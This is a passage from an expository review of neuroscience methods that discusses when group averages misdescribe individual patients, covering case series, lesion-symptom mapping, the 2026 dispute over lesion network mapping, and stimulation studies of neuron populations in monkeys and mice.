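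Some predictions concern correlations across patients, so no single case can test them. One model of speech production implied that patients with a higher proportion of meaning errors, such as "fork" for "spoon", would also have a higher proportion of real words, such as "mat" for "cat", among their sound errors. Nickels and Howard examined a case series in 1995 and found that the predicted relationship did not hold.

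A single patient can also count against a causal claim based on a correlation across patients. People who lose the ability to read made-up words after brain damage usually have trouble with the sounds of spoken words too. Some researchers concluded that the problem with sounds causes the reading problem, and one study found that the two were correlated in severity. Nickels and colleagues point to a patient known as H.B., who was as bad at manipulating speech sounds as many people with this reading disorder but read made-up words with normal speed and accuracy. If H.B.'s results are reliable, trouble manipulating speech sounds does not necessarily impair the reading of made-up words, however strong the correlation is in other patients.

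The study that found the correlation could not have included H.B., because it recruited only people with reading problems. To test whether poor sound processing causes poor reading, researchers would need to recruit people with poor sound processing, regardless of how well they read.

Exceptions may not be rare. Castles and colleagues tested about 3,000 children and older readers who were not selected for reading ability. Skill at reading irregular words correlates highly with skill at reading made-up words, but about one reader in ten was severely impaired on irregular words and normal on made-up ones. Others showed the reverse. These differences were developmental, not the result of injury, but the profiles resemble those of patients A and B.

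An outlier may also result from something irrelevant. For example, a patient with a hearing problem could do badly on a test of word meaning because they misheard the words. Schwartz and Dell suggested giving outliers extra tests to find the explanation. Nickels and colleagues object that researchers should give those tests to every patient. If researchers find a hearing problem in the outlier but don't test the others, they can't know whether patients who fit the theory also have one.

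Case series also let researchers test whether an effect is the same for every patient. In one study of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, a statistical test showed that cues such as a word's first sound helped some patients more than others. A second study examined whether matching words to pictures helped patients name the pictures later. The same test found no significant difference in benefit between patients, although their naming scores afterwards ranged from 13 to 88 per cent. An average is therefore easier to defend in the second study, but a non-significant result in a small series is only weak evidence that everyone benefited equally.

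### Comparing causes of damage

Researchers who study the frontal lobes often combine patients with strokes and patients with tumours, because few hospitals see enough of either. But a stroke kills cells suddenly, while some slow-growing tumours invade tissue that continues to work. In *The impact of different aetiologies on the cognitive performance of frontal patients*, Cipolotti and colleagues tested whether the cause of the damage affected patients' scores.

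The researchers screened the records of 164 patients at a London hospital and kept 100, all with damage confined to one frontal lobe. Of these, 29 had had a stroke, 24 a low-grade tumour, 20 a high-grade tumour and 27 a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. Surgeons had already operated on all the tumours. Four tests measured reasoning, resistance to distraction, word production and task switching, and a fifth measured object naming. They adjusted the scores for age and for an estimate of IQ before the illness, based on a reading test. The age adjustment mattered because the meningioma patients were 58 on average and the low-grade tumour patients only 38.

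After these adjustments, the four groups did not differ significantly on any of the five tests or, where scans allowed a comparison, in the location or volume of the damage. Age and prior IQ affected the scores much more clearly than the cause of damage did. An earlier study had found that patients with left-sided strokes did worse than patients with left-sided tumours on four of six language tests, but its stroke patients were older and it had not adjusted for age.

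Two of the narrower comparisons were exceptions. Stroke patients differed from all tumour patients combined on task switching (*p* = 0.031) and from high-grade tumour patients on naming (*p* = 0.026). With so many comparisons, two such results could easily arise by chance, and Cipolotti and colleagues note that the first would not survive correction for multiple testing.

A null result can mean that the groups are alike or that the study was too small to detect a difference. Cipolotti and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 902 patients to detect an effect as small as the one they observed on the distraction test. But this was one of the smallest effects in the study. The cause of damage accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation left after adjustment on the distraction test, compared with about 9 per cent on task switching. The same kind of calculation shows that fewer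 than 120 patients would be needed to detect an effect as large as the one on task switching. The study had 100 patients, but not all of them took every test, and the degrees of freedom imply that only about 62 were in the task-switching analysis. The study could therefore have missed a moderate difference.

Another weakness of the 902 figure is that it is calculated as if the observed effect were the true one. A confidence interval for each difference between groups would be more informative, since it would show how large a difference is compatible with the data.

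This design compares the average scores of stroke patients and tumour patients, so even a much larger study could not show that the individual patients were alike. If each group contained the same mixture of people like A and people like B, the averages would match exactly. The results somewhat support combining patients with different causes of frontal damage when the question is about average scores on these tests, but they don't show that the average describes the individual patients, which was Caramazza's concern.

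### Placing patients along continuous dimensions

In *Using principal component analysis to capture individual differences*, Halai and colleagues tried to describe a group of patients without averaging them together. The 31 patients had lived with aphasia for at least a year after a single stroke, and its severity ranged from minimal to extreme. Each person described a picture aloud and took many tests of language and reasoning, which together produced about 20 scores.

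Principal component analysis finds weighted combinations of scores that account for as much of the variation between people as possible. If patients who do badly on one test of speech sounds also do badly on the others, those tests will contribute heavily to the same component. Halai and colleagues then rotated the components so that each test contributed mainly to one, which made the components easier to interpret. Each patient received a score on every component.

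The largest of the four components, which reflected skill with speech sounds, accounted for 54.8 per cent of the variation. Word meaning accounted for 11.6 per cent, reasoning and problem solving for 8.3 per cent, and the amount of speech produced for 6.3 per cent. If the patients had differed only in severity, one component should have been enough. The result is therefore evidence against treating people with aphasia as one group with one kind of deficit, although a single component did account for more than half of the variation.

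In Halai and colleagues' data, patients with comparable reasoning scores could differ greatly in how much they spoke, which an average would have hidden. The researchers split the group in half by reasoning score and picked out the patients with the lowest and highest speech-quantity scores in each half. In the better-reasoning half, the lowest scorer had Broca's aphasia and the highest had anomic aphasia, in which the main difficulty is finding words. The other half had a similar contrast.

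Halai and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't find a component for an ability that nobody measured, and their tests did not cover grammar or writing in any detail. They also had only 31 patients for about 20 scores, so another sample might produce somewhat different components. The method retains far more about each person than a mean does, but it describes everyone using components derived from patterns shared across the group, so it could treat an exceptional patient like H.B. as unexplained variation.

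### Single-person designs and individual deviation

Fischer, Nilsson and Ebner (2023) want individual results to come first even in studies of emotion in healthy brains. In *Why the Single-N Design Should Be the Default in Affective Neuroscience*, they recommend testing one person, or a few, many times under each condition. Their reasoning is close to Caramazza's. They argue that when an average response matches few participants, calling it an effect "at the group level" doesn't help, because a group has no nervous system.

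Fischer and colleagues think researchers should establish that an effect is real in individuals before asking how widely it applies. But a few people provide little information about a population. If four in five people show an effect, five people chosen at random will all show it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so five consistent cases can't rule out a substantial minority of exceptions. Fischer and colleagues accept that the design is unsuitable for estimating how common a disorder is, and that it may fail when the first test changes the response to the second, as can happen in studies of surprise. Extra testing also can't show how a patient with a permanent lesion would have done without the lesion, so researchers still have to rely on healthy people or an estimate of the patient's earlier ability.

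*Beyond the average patient* (Verdi, Marquand and colleagues, 2021) criticises dementia studies that compare the mean of a patient group with the mean of a healthy group. One response is to sort patients into subtypes. Several studies of Alzheimer's disease have found subtypes in which brain tissue shrinks mainly in the medial temporal lobe, mainly in the parietal lobe, or more widely. But the number of subtypes varies between studies, and this approach still assumes that all patients within a subtype are alike.

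Verdi and colleagues favour normative models, which work like the growth charts that doctors use for children. A model learns from a large healthy sample how thick each part of the cortex usually is at a given age, and how much it varies. The deviation of one patient in one region is then

*z* = (observed thickness − expected thickness) / standard deviation

If the expected thickness is 2.5 mm, the standard deviation is 0.15 mm and the patient's cortex measures 2.2 mm, *z* is −2. Repeating the calculation for each region gives a map of where the patient's brain is unusual. Two patients with the same diagnosis can have quite different maps.

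This approach needs far more data than a single-case study, because the healthy sample must be large enough to show the normal range at each age. The map can also be misleading if the patient comes from a population the sample doesn't represent. Healthy regions can also look abnormally thin by chance. If thickness is normally distributed, a healthy person measured in 100 regions will on average have about two with a *z* below −2.

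An abnormality also doesn't necessarily cause symptoms. Verdi and colleagues cite post-mortem research that found amyloid plaques, a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease, in the cortex of more than half of older people without dementia, while almost 20 per cent of people with dementia had none. Even an accurate map of how a patient differs from the norm may therefore not explain their symptoms.

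## Lesion maps that use an average brain

To find which part of the brain a symptom depends on, researchers often combine the scans of many patients into one map. At each point in the brain, lesion-symptom mapping compares the average score of patients who have damage there with that of patients who don't. Lesion network mapping also considers what each damaged area connects to, but it takes those connections from an average of healthy brains instead of the patient's own. Since January 2026, researchers have been arguing over whether the resulting maps can be used to distinguish one disorder from another.

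### Comparing scores at each point

Elizabeth Bates and colleagues introduced the standard form of lesion-symptom mapping in *Voxel-based lesion–symptom mapping* (2003). A voxel is one of the small cubes that make up a brain scan. Researchers line up every patient's scan with a standard brain and mark the voxels that the lesion covers. At each voxel, they compare the mean scores of patients with and without damage there, and colour the voxel according to the difference. Bates and colleagues used this method on 101 people with aphasia after damage to the left hemisphere. Poor fluency was associated mainly with damage towards the front of the brain, and poor comprehension with damage further back.

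Each voxel's colour shows the difference between two group averages, and the groups may differ in more than damage to that voxel. Large lesions cover more voxels and usually do more harm, so a voxel that only large lesions reach can look important when it isn't. *Critical Network Lesion-Symptom Mapping* (Walker, Kurteff and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the method's weaknesses, along with its treatment of every voxel as independent.

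Voxels are not independent, because a blocked artery starves all the tissue it supplies. Suppose a task needs both region A and region B, and region X lies between them and contributes nothing. Strokes in one artery damage A and X, and strokes in another damage B and X:

| Number of patients | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A and X | 60 |
| 20 | B and X | 60 |
| 60 | None of these | 80 |

Patients with damage at X average 60 and the others average 80, a difference of 20 points. Patients with damage at A also average 60, but those without it average only 75, because 20 of them have damage at B. The difference is 15 points at A and likewise at B. The map therefore peaks at X, which plays no part in the task.

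A larger study would find the same false peak, since strokes would still follow the same arteries. In *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (2014), Yee-Haur Mah and colleagues concluded from scans of 581 people with acute strokes that correlated damage consistently shifts the regions that lesion maps identify away from their true locations. The size of the shift depends on which regions the function needs, so nobody can correct an old map without already knowing those regions.

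Mah and colleagues recommended methods that analyse the whole pattern of damage at once. These can help if the patterns vary enough, but not in the example above, where every patient with damage at X also has damage at A or B. Only a patient with damage at X alone would settle that question. In *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026) ran 384,780 analyses on scans from 959 stroke survivors, using simulated test scores so that they knew the right answer. Methods that analyse voxels jointly produced maps that matched the true region more closely overall, but testing voxels one at a time found the region more often and covered more of it.

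### Reading connections from healthy brains

Patients with the same symptom sometimes have lesions that hardly overlap, which leaves lesion-symptom mapping with little to find. One explanation is that the lesions all disrupt the same network at different points. Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues developed lesion network mapping in 2015 to look for such networks, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. The procedure has three steps:

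1. Researchers transfer the outline of each patient's lesion to a standard brain.
2. They look up that area's connections in a normative connectome, which usually comes from about 1,000 healthy people scanned at rest. In each healthy person, they correlate the area's average activity over time with the activity of every other voxel. They then combine the results into one map for the lesion.
3. They average the maps of all the lesions, or keep the voxels that most of the lesions connect to, for example at least 75 per cent of them.

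Two regions count as "connected" here if their activity is correlated, whether or not nerve fibres join them directly. The patient contributes only the position and shape of the lesion, and everything else in the map comes from other people's brains.

Some studies add symptom scores in the third step, so that the map shows the voxels where stronger connections to the lesions correlate with worse symptoms. Researchers have also applied the procedure to shrunken tissue, brain stimulation sites and areas that become active during a task.

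### The procedure as a matrix product

In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) show that the procedure reduces to a short calculation. They divide the brain into about 1,000 regions and average the healthy people's connections into one table, *C*, with a row and a column for each region. To map a lesion, they take the row for the region it covers, or average the rows if it covers several. On 100 real and 100 synthetic lesions, this shortcut gave almost the same maps as the usual software (mean *r* = 0.96). It also cut the computing time for 50 lesions from at least ten hours to under ten seconds.

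Three invented regions are enough to show what happens next. Let *C* be:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Region 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Region 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

A patient with a lesion in region 1 has the map (1.0, 0.6, 0.1), which is the first row. A patient with a lesion in region 3 has the map (0.1, 0.7, 1.0). Adding the two gives (1.1, 1.3, 1.1). The highest value is at region 2, where neither patient has damage. The method is meant to find results like this, which suggest a common site linking two separate lesions.

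For a whole group, let *M* be a table with one row per patient, containing a 1 for the region with the lesion and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying *M* by *C* gives one map per patient, and adding those maps gives the group's network:

LNM = Σ(*M* × *C*)

Adding a third patient, with a lesion in region 2, brings the total to (1.7, 2.3, 1.8). These are also the row sums of *C*; the first, for example, is 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.7. A region's row sum, which van den Heuvel and colleagues call its degree, measures how strongly it is connected to the rest of the brain. We can't learn anything about the disorder from this total, because any disorder whose lesions were spread evenly over the three regions would produce it.

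Real studies don't have a lesion in every region, but this can still happen if the lesions are scattered. Each lesion then corresponds to a more or less random row of *C*. As the number of lesions grows, the average of their rows approaches the average of all the rows, which is the row sums divided by the number of regions. In van den Heuvel and colleagues' simulations, maps from ten or more scattered lesions correlated with the row sums at above 0.44. With 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for these studies, the correlation was above 0.62.

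The formula also shows where information about a disorder could survive. Adding the maps at the end gives the same answer as adding up the lesions first, so

LNM = *h* × *C*

where *h* is a list of how many lesions fall in each region. Two disorders can therefore have different maps, but only if their lesions tend to fall in different places. When lesions cluster, the map resembles the connections of the area where they cluster. About half the lesions in one amnesia study were in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and the published map had a correlation of only 0.12 with the row sums of the whole table. It correlated almost perfectly with the sum of the rows that the lesions touched.

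The version with symptom scores multiplies each patient's map by that patient's standardised score before adding the maps together. Standardised scores add up to zero, so anything that all the lesion maps have in common cancels out, and the total no longer has to approach the row sums for the reason just given. Van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that the total is still constrained by *C*, because a few broad patterns account for most of the table and tend to appear in the total whatever the scores are. In the published maps of this type for which they report a correlation with the strongest pattern, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, ignoring sign.

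### How alike the published maps are

Van den Heuvel and colleagues found 201 studies that used or discussed the method, and re-analysed 102 networks from 72 of them. The average correlation between networks, ignoring sign, was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two maps with a correlation of 0.40 share about 16 per cent of their variance, so the published maps are in general only moderately similar. Some pairs are very close, however. The maps for amnesia and psychosis correlated at 0.80, and a typical network correlated above 0.6 with about 24 of the others.

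A test with random lesions gives stronger evidence. The researchers took a published map for disrupted agency, in which people feel that they don't control their own actions, and moved its lesions to other places 1,000 times. The new maps had a median correlation with the original of 0.75 when the researchers rotated the lesions together across the surface of the brain, and 0.84 when they placed them completely at random. In this case at least, the map that seemed to show the network behind the symptom looked much the same without the lesions that had caused it.

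They also scrambled *C*, keeping the number of connections each region had but changing which regions they led to. For four of the published maps, the results from the scrambled table correlated with the originals at between 0.66 and 0.94. A map that changes little when *C* is scrambled can't depend much on which regions are connected to which.

Finally, van den Heuvel and colleagues tried to reproduce the maps from nine basic features of *C*, including its row sums and its main groups of connected regions. The nine features explained 93 per cent of the variance in the ordinary maps, on average, and 79 per cent in those that used symptom scores. They conclude that the published maps contain no substantive information about the disorders. The figures don't quite support that, because two disorders could have different maps that combine the same nine features in different proportions.

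This leaves open the possibility that suitable statistical tests could isolate what is specific to each disorder. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who has not used the method, suggested this to The Transmitter in January, saying that the maps look very similar but are not identical. Luca Cocchi, who co-wrote the critique, thought the method was "probably not salvageable".

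### Comparing with other lesions

In February 2026, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard Medical School posted a preprint reanalyzing their own data. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that they compared the hypothesis that the maps are specific to a disorder with the hypothesis that the method is mathematically flawed. Siddiqi said the results supported the method. He and his colleagues argue that they had long known that the maps overlap and had addressed this with specificity testing, which they say the critique left out.

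A specificity test compares maps from lesions that cause a symptom with maps from lesions that cause other symptoms. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application*, for example, compares 21 cases of somatic symptoms with 97 other lesions, and separately with random locations of the same size. The researchers shuffled the cases and controls 5,000 times to see how large a difference would arise by chance.

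The three-region example shows why this can work. Suppose two disorders have 30 patients each, with lesions in regions 1, 2 and 3 as follows:

| | Lesions in each region | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder P | 12, 9, 9 | 18.3, 22.5, 16.5 |
| Disorder Q | 9, 9, 12 | 15.6, 22.8, 19.2 |
| P minus Q | 3, 0, −3 | 2.7, −0.3, −2.7 |

Both maps peak at region 2, so someone who saw only the maps might think the two disorders had a common cause there. Subtracting one map from the other nearly removes region 2 and leaves a contrast between regions 1 and 3, where the lesions differ. This difference can be meaningful even though all the numbers come from one table.

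Van den Heuvel and colleagues discussed specificity tests and considered them largely redundant. A mixed group of control lesions will produce a map close to the row sums, so the test only shows whether the patients' map differs from the row sums instead of from zero. Yet that comparison seems more useful, since lesions scattered at random would produce the row sums.

Their other criticism is harder to answer. They simulated about 500,000 lesions and applied the usual thresholds. Sets of lesions that overlapped only slightly passed both the specificity test and the basic test for shared connections 64 per cent of the time, and sets that overlapped a little more passed 97 per cent of the time. The simulation included no symptoms, and the program had simply placed the lesions near one another. Passing the tests therefore shows that the lesions cluster. In real patients, they may cluster because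 damage there causes the symptom or because strokes follow arteries, as Mah and colleagues found.

The results depend heavily on the choice of control lesions, and researchers have not always been clear about that choice. Fox told Askham that he and his colleagues had never published a clear guide to the analysis, and that readers could easily miss the importance of the specificity test. Van den Heuvel told her he did not think further testing could solve the basic problem. In April, Siddiqi and Fox were still waiting for a formal response from their critics.

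### Comparing with random lesions

A null model shows what a method produces when there is nothing to find. For lesion network mapping, researchers can move the lesions to random places many times, keep the connectome fixed, and check whether the real map stands out from the random ones. In the May 2026 preprint *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues build on a similar proposal by Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash. Cui and Zhu's team moves each lesion 10,000 times while preserving its size and shape and how much the lesions overlap. A highly connected region, such as the insula, then needs a stronger effect than other regions to stand out, because random lesions often connect to it too.

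Cui and colleagues report results for four symptoms. The map for visual deficits (40 lesions) kept the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. The amnesia map (43 lesions) kept the hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex, and the stuttering map (20 lesions) kept the putamen, a structure involved in movement. No regions remained for migraine, but that dataset had only 11 lesions, so the test may have been too weak to detect any. No regions remained for 100 synthetic lesions or for 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of disorders, as expected if the test works.

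Van den Heuvel and colleagues had also tried comparisons with random lesions, and 70 of the 78 maps they could test failed. They are also wary of null models in principle, because random lesions produce maps too similar to cover a meaningful range of alternatives. But that similarity could make a map that did differ easy to spot. The two sets of results suggest that some maps contain information about a symptom, though many of the published ones may not.

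Cui and colleagues also want researchers to compare related symptoms. A large pool of unrelated lesions resembles a random scatter, so comparing a symptom's lesions with that pool may not reveal much about the symptom. They studied people unaware of their own paralysis (95 lesions) and people unaware of their own blindness (24 lesions). After removing what the two maps had in common, they found movement regions for the first condition and visual regions for the second. The result is plausible, but people who are blind after a brain injury usually have damage in the visual system, so the contrast may largely reflect where the lesions were.

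To check the method against a known answer, they replaced lesions with places that become active during tasks. Places from language experiments led to a language network, and places from movement experiments led to a movement network. This too was a fairly easy test, because those places were already in or near the networks.

Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, told Askham that there might be something interesting about the map that different disorders share. In March, she and her colleagues posted a preprint showing that symptom-based maps for unrelated conditions also converge on a similar pattern. Van den Heuvel and colleagues reply that the convergence follows from the arithmetic and would appear with a scrambled connectome too, so it can't count as evidence of a biological network shared by many disorders.

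### Whether the maps help patients

Fox has argued that the most important test is whether a map helps patients, and at least seven clinical trials rely on the method. Treatment outcomes are useful evidence because they don't come from the connectome. *Lesion-related epilepsy maps to a common brain network* derived a network from lesions that cause epilepsy, then examined 30 sites in the thalamus where other patients had received electrical stimulation. Stimulation at sites more strongly connected to the network was associated with better seizure control (*r* = 0.63). With only 30 sites, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.81, so the association could be modest or very strong.

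Even a successful treatment would not show that a map is specific to one disorder. Stimulating a highly connected region might help people with several conditions, and a trial comparing it with sham stimulation would then be positive for each of them. To show that the map had led to a better target, researchers would need to compare that target with the conventional one. Van den Heuvel and colleagues want researchers to reassess the proposed targets before abandoning sites known to work.

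### When a patient's wiring differs from the average

The dispute so far concerns the use of one table for every disorder. That problem would remain even if all patients had exactly the average wiring, because scattered lesions would still produce the row sums. Using an average of healthy people for every patient raises a separate objection, which is that a patient's brain may be connected differently. A map could be wrong for such a patient even if every disorder had its own distinct map.

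Salvalaggio, De Filippo De Grazia and colleagues (2020), in *Post-stroke deficit prediction from lesion and indirect structural and functional disconnection*, tested how well average connections predict individual patients' language, memory, attention, movement and vision scores soon after a stroke. Their baseline used the location and size of the lesion. They compared this with two estimates based on healthy people: which nerve fibres the lesion would have cut, and which regions' activity would normally correlate with activity in the damaged area. Lesion network mapping uses the second estimate.

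Correlations from healthy people predicted very little, explaining between 1 and 18 per cent of the variance in most scores and 38 per cent for loss of vision on the right side. Correlations that the researchers measured directly in some of the patients predicted deficits clearly better. The maps from healthy people had looked anatomically sensible for every kind of deficit, so a map can look plausible without predicting deficits well.

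Boes, who helped develop the method, wrote in a letter (Boes 2021, *Lesion network mapping*) that the weak predictions matched some of his own unpublished observations and had made him more cautious. Other proponents disagreed. They reported that their standard procedure correctly linked verbal memory to the left hippocampus, and that a single score for how much each lesion affected the network gave better predictions. But they measured prediction by squaring the correlation between that score and the patients' test results, whereas Salvalaggio and colleagues had fitted a regression to the whole map.

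In *A novel stroke lesion network mapping approach*, Pini, Salvalaggio and colleagues (2021) then tried to improve the method. A stroke often destroys both grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons, and white matter, which consists mostly of fibres and gives a weaker signal. Averaging over the whole lesion mixes their signals. Pini and colleagues instead used only the voxels in the lesion whose activity varied together most strongly in healthy people. They tested 123 patients two weeks after a first stroke and obtained usable maps for 117.

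The new method averaged connections within the lesion better, and its maps matched known brain networks more closely and correlated more strongly with the patients' deficits. But it still used other people's connections, and it did no better than the old method when the researchers left out one patient at a time, fitted their model to the rest and predicted the left-out patient's score.

Pini and colleagues suggest one reason. After a stroke, activity in the two hemispheres becomes less coordinated, and some networks that normally work separately become more closely linked. These changes can reach regions with no direct connection to the damage, and they are related to how badly patients do. Scans of healthy people can show which regions the damaged area works with on average, but not how the rest of a patient's brain has responded to the stroke.

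An average can still work well for a different kind of connection, the fibres that a lesion cuts. In Salvalaggio and colleagues' study, estimates of this damage were also based on data from healthy people, yet they predicted deficits about as well as the lesion itself did. *Post-stroke outcome prediction based on lesion-derived features* reports that, across several studies, the lesion's location and size explain 10 to 35 per cent of the variance in performance, and estimated fibre damage explains 16 to 58 per cent. These ranges come from different patients and tests, so they don't show that fibre damage is the better predictor.

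Measuring a patient's own fibres doesn't always help either. *Mapping lesion, structural disconnection, and functional disconnection to symptoms in semantic aphasia* describes a study by Halai and colleagues that measured them in people with aphasia and found no improvement over looking at the damaged tissue. This may be because the main fibre pathways run in similar places in most people, so the lesion's position already shows most of what has been cut.

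Researchers can check how much a result depends on which average they use. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit*, looked for a network common to the places where people with depression have unusually little grey matter. They state that they assume healthy connections are a reasonable approximation, and they repeated the analysis with a second group of healthy people and with a connectome from patients with depression. This tests whether the choice of group matters, but not whether any group's average fits an individual, because the patients' connectome is also an average.

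Salvalaggio and colleagues' comparison can't fully answer that question either. A scan taken after a stroke reflects both how the patient's brain was connected before and how the stroke changed it, and either could explain why the patients' own scans predicted their deficits better. To separate these explanations, researchers would need scans from before the patients' strokes.

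## Stimulating and silencing mixed groups of neurons

Stimulating or silencing neurons, unlike a stroke, lets researchers compare the same animal with and without the intervention, often by randomly mixing the two kinds of trial. But most of these methods act on many neurons at once. If those neurons do different jobs, the change in behaviour combines all their effects, and the change in their average activity may reveal little about what any one of them did.

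### What each method does to a group

Electrical stimulation passes current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire whatever their function. The size of the affected region depends on the electrode and the strength of the current, according to a review by Cicmil and Krug (2015), *Playing the electric light orchestra*. The effects can also differ between people. In one group of patients, stimulation had an effect at two-thirds of face-selective sites, making the patients see faces or briefly stopping them from naming familiar ones. In another study, stimulation over a face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. Cicmil and Krug suggest that the patients' brains may have differed, or that researchers may not fully understand how current affects the tissue under an electrode.

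Even neurons that researchers select with optogenetics don't all respond alike. In *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception*, researchers used blue light to excite neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of two monkeys. They recorded from 1,031 single neurons and small clusters near the light. About 58 per cent responded, and 8 per cent of those fired less. The light could not directly inhibit neurons, so other neurons probably inhibited those that fired less.

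Inactivating drugs such as muscimol imitate the brain's main inhibitory chemical. They suppress most of the neurons they reach, usually for hours, so an experimenter can't turn the suppression on and off between trials.

### Neurons that prefer the same direction

Averaging over a group of neurons does little harm if they all do much the same thing. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome used such a group in the middle temporal area (MT) of rhesus monkeys, where more than 90 per cent of neurons respond mainly to motion in one direction. Neighbouring MT neurons respond most to the same direction, so a small current can drive a group with similar responses. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the experiment alongside related work.

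Each monkey watched a patch of flickering dots. Some of the dots moved together in one direction and the rest appeared at random. The researchers could make the task harder by reducing the share that moved together. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions it had seen, and received a drink if it was right. One of the two directions was always the one the neurons at the electrode preferred. On half the trials, chosen at random, the researchers stimulated those neurons while the dots were visible. They used a 10-microamp current, which earlier work suggested would directly activate neurons only within about 0.085 mm of the electrode's tip.

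The researchers expressed the effect of stimulation as the extra percentage of dots that would have had to move in the preferred direction to change the monkey's choices by the same amount. This was 7.7 per cent at one site and 20.1 per cent at another. Stimulation had a significant effect at 30 of the 62 sites tested in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed choices towards the preferred direction.

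The neurons' agreement matters because the monkey might decide by comparing neurons that prefer opposite directions. To compare single neurons with the monkey's performance, Newsome and colleagues assumed that a decision depends on which of two such neurons fires more. Suppose one fires 30 times and the other 25. Stimulation that adds 10 spikes to the first alone raises the difference from 5 to 15. If it adds 10 spikes to both, average activity rises twice as much but the difference is still 5, so the choice doesn't change. An experimenter who stimulated such a mixed group might wrongly conclude that MT has no part in judging motion.

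In one recording, the neurons' preferred direction reversed between two sites 0.25 mm apart, and stimulating the two sites biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. So the current must have acted mostly on the intended neurons, at least in that case. But Newsome and colleagues could check preferred directions only along the electrode's path, and stimulation had no significant effect at about half the sites.

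### A difference the experimenters had not measured

The effects may be missing partly because neurons with the same preferred direction differ in other ways. Many MT neurons also respond to disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that helps us see depth. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) measured how strongly neurons responded to disparity at 102 sites in three monkeys, then repeated the dot experiment at those sites. Depth was irrelevant to the task.

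In two of the monkeys, stimulation had large effects at sites with weak disparity tuning and little or no effect at sites with strong tuning. At one weakly tuned site, it had the same effect as adding 38.7 per cent extra dots. The correlations between disparity tuning and the size of the effect in these monkeys were −0.69 and −0.52. In the third monkey, the correlation was −0.025, and stimulation often had an effect at both kinds of site.

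DeAngelis and Newsome suggest that the monkeys used different strategies and that the third used more of MT than the others. The third monkey could also judge direction with fewer dots moving together, which would be expected if it used more neurons. Three animals are too few to establish that link, however. If this explanation is right, even a correct average over the three monkeys would misdescribe how each of them did the task.

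After one of the first two monkeys later learned to judge depth instead of direction, stimulation had its largest effects at sites with strong disparity tuning. Whether neurons are similar enough to treat as a group can therefore depend on the task, much as the effect of total cholesterol depended on the disease in Spirtes and Scheines's example.

### Firing rates that change places

Stimulation can change the activity of individual neurons a great deal while leaving the group's average almost the same. In *Mechanisms underlying reshuffling of visual responses by optogenetic stimulation*, Sanzeni, Palmigiano and colleagues (2022) analysed recordings from V1 in mice and monkeys. The animals saw striped patterns of varying contrast, with and without optogenetic stimulation of excitatory neurons.

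In monkeys, light changed a neuron's firing by an average of −0.7 spikes per second, but the standard deviation of the changes was 43. When the pattern had high contrast, 37 of 50 neurons fired less under the light. Yet the distribution of firing rates did not change significantly at any contrast. Three invented neurons show how this can happen:

| Spikes per second | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Mean |
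|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without light | 10 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| With light | 70 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Change | +60 | −30 | −30 | 0 |

The group has the same three firing rates before and after, so its mean and spread are unchanged, but every neuron's rate has changed by at least 30 spikes per second. Sanzeni and colleagues call this reshuffling.

Reshuffling requires a particular relation between a neuron's starting rate, *r*, and its change under light, Δ*r*. The variance of the new rates is

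Var(*r* + Δ*r*) = Var(*r*) + Var(Δ*r*) + 2Cov(*r*, Δ*r*)

If the changes were unrelated to the starting rates, the covariance would be zero and the rates would become more spread out. For the spread to stay the same, the covariance must be −½Var(Δ*r*). In the table, the changes have a variance of 1,800 and their covariance with the starting rates is −900. Neurons that start with high rates must therefore tend to lose activity, and those that start with low rates must tend to gain it. In the monkey recordings, the ratio of covariance to variance was close to −½ at high contrast.

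That agreement isn't separate evidence of reshuffling, since the ratio has to be −½ whenever the spread stays the same. Random error in measuring the rates would also make the covariance negative. But many neurons' rates either rose or fell consistently at every contrast, which is hard to explain by random error. The claim that the distribution stayed the same is less secure, because a test with about 50 neurons could miss a modest change.

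Sanzeni and colleagues reproduced the effect in model networks with random connections. Light drives the excitatory neurons, which drive inhibitory neurons. If the connections and the visual input are strong enough, the resulting inhibition cancels the average increase in activity. Individual neurons' activity still changes, because neurons differ in their connections and in how strongly they respond to light. In the version published in 2023, Sanzeni and colleagues report that a more realistic model produces the same result at lower strengths.

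Reshuffling was weaker in mice, where light raised firing by an average of 4.2 spikes per second (standard deviation 8.9). *Feedforward Inhibition Allows Input Summation to Vary in Recurrent Cortical Networks* also found a simpler pattern in mouse V1, where a visual stimulus added nearly the same amount of firing even after light had raised the neurons' baseline by about 10 spikes per second. An average change may therefore summarize the stimulation well in one species and poorly in another.

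### Uneven effects on the surrounding neurons

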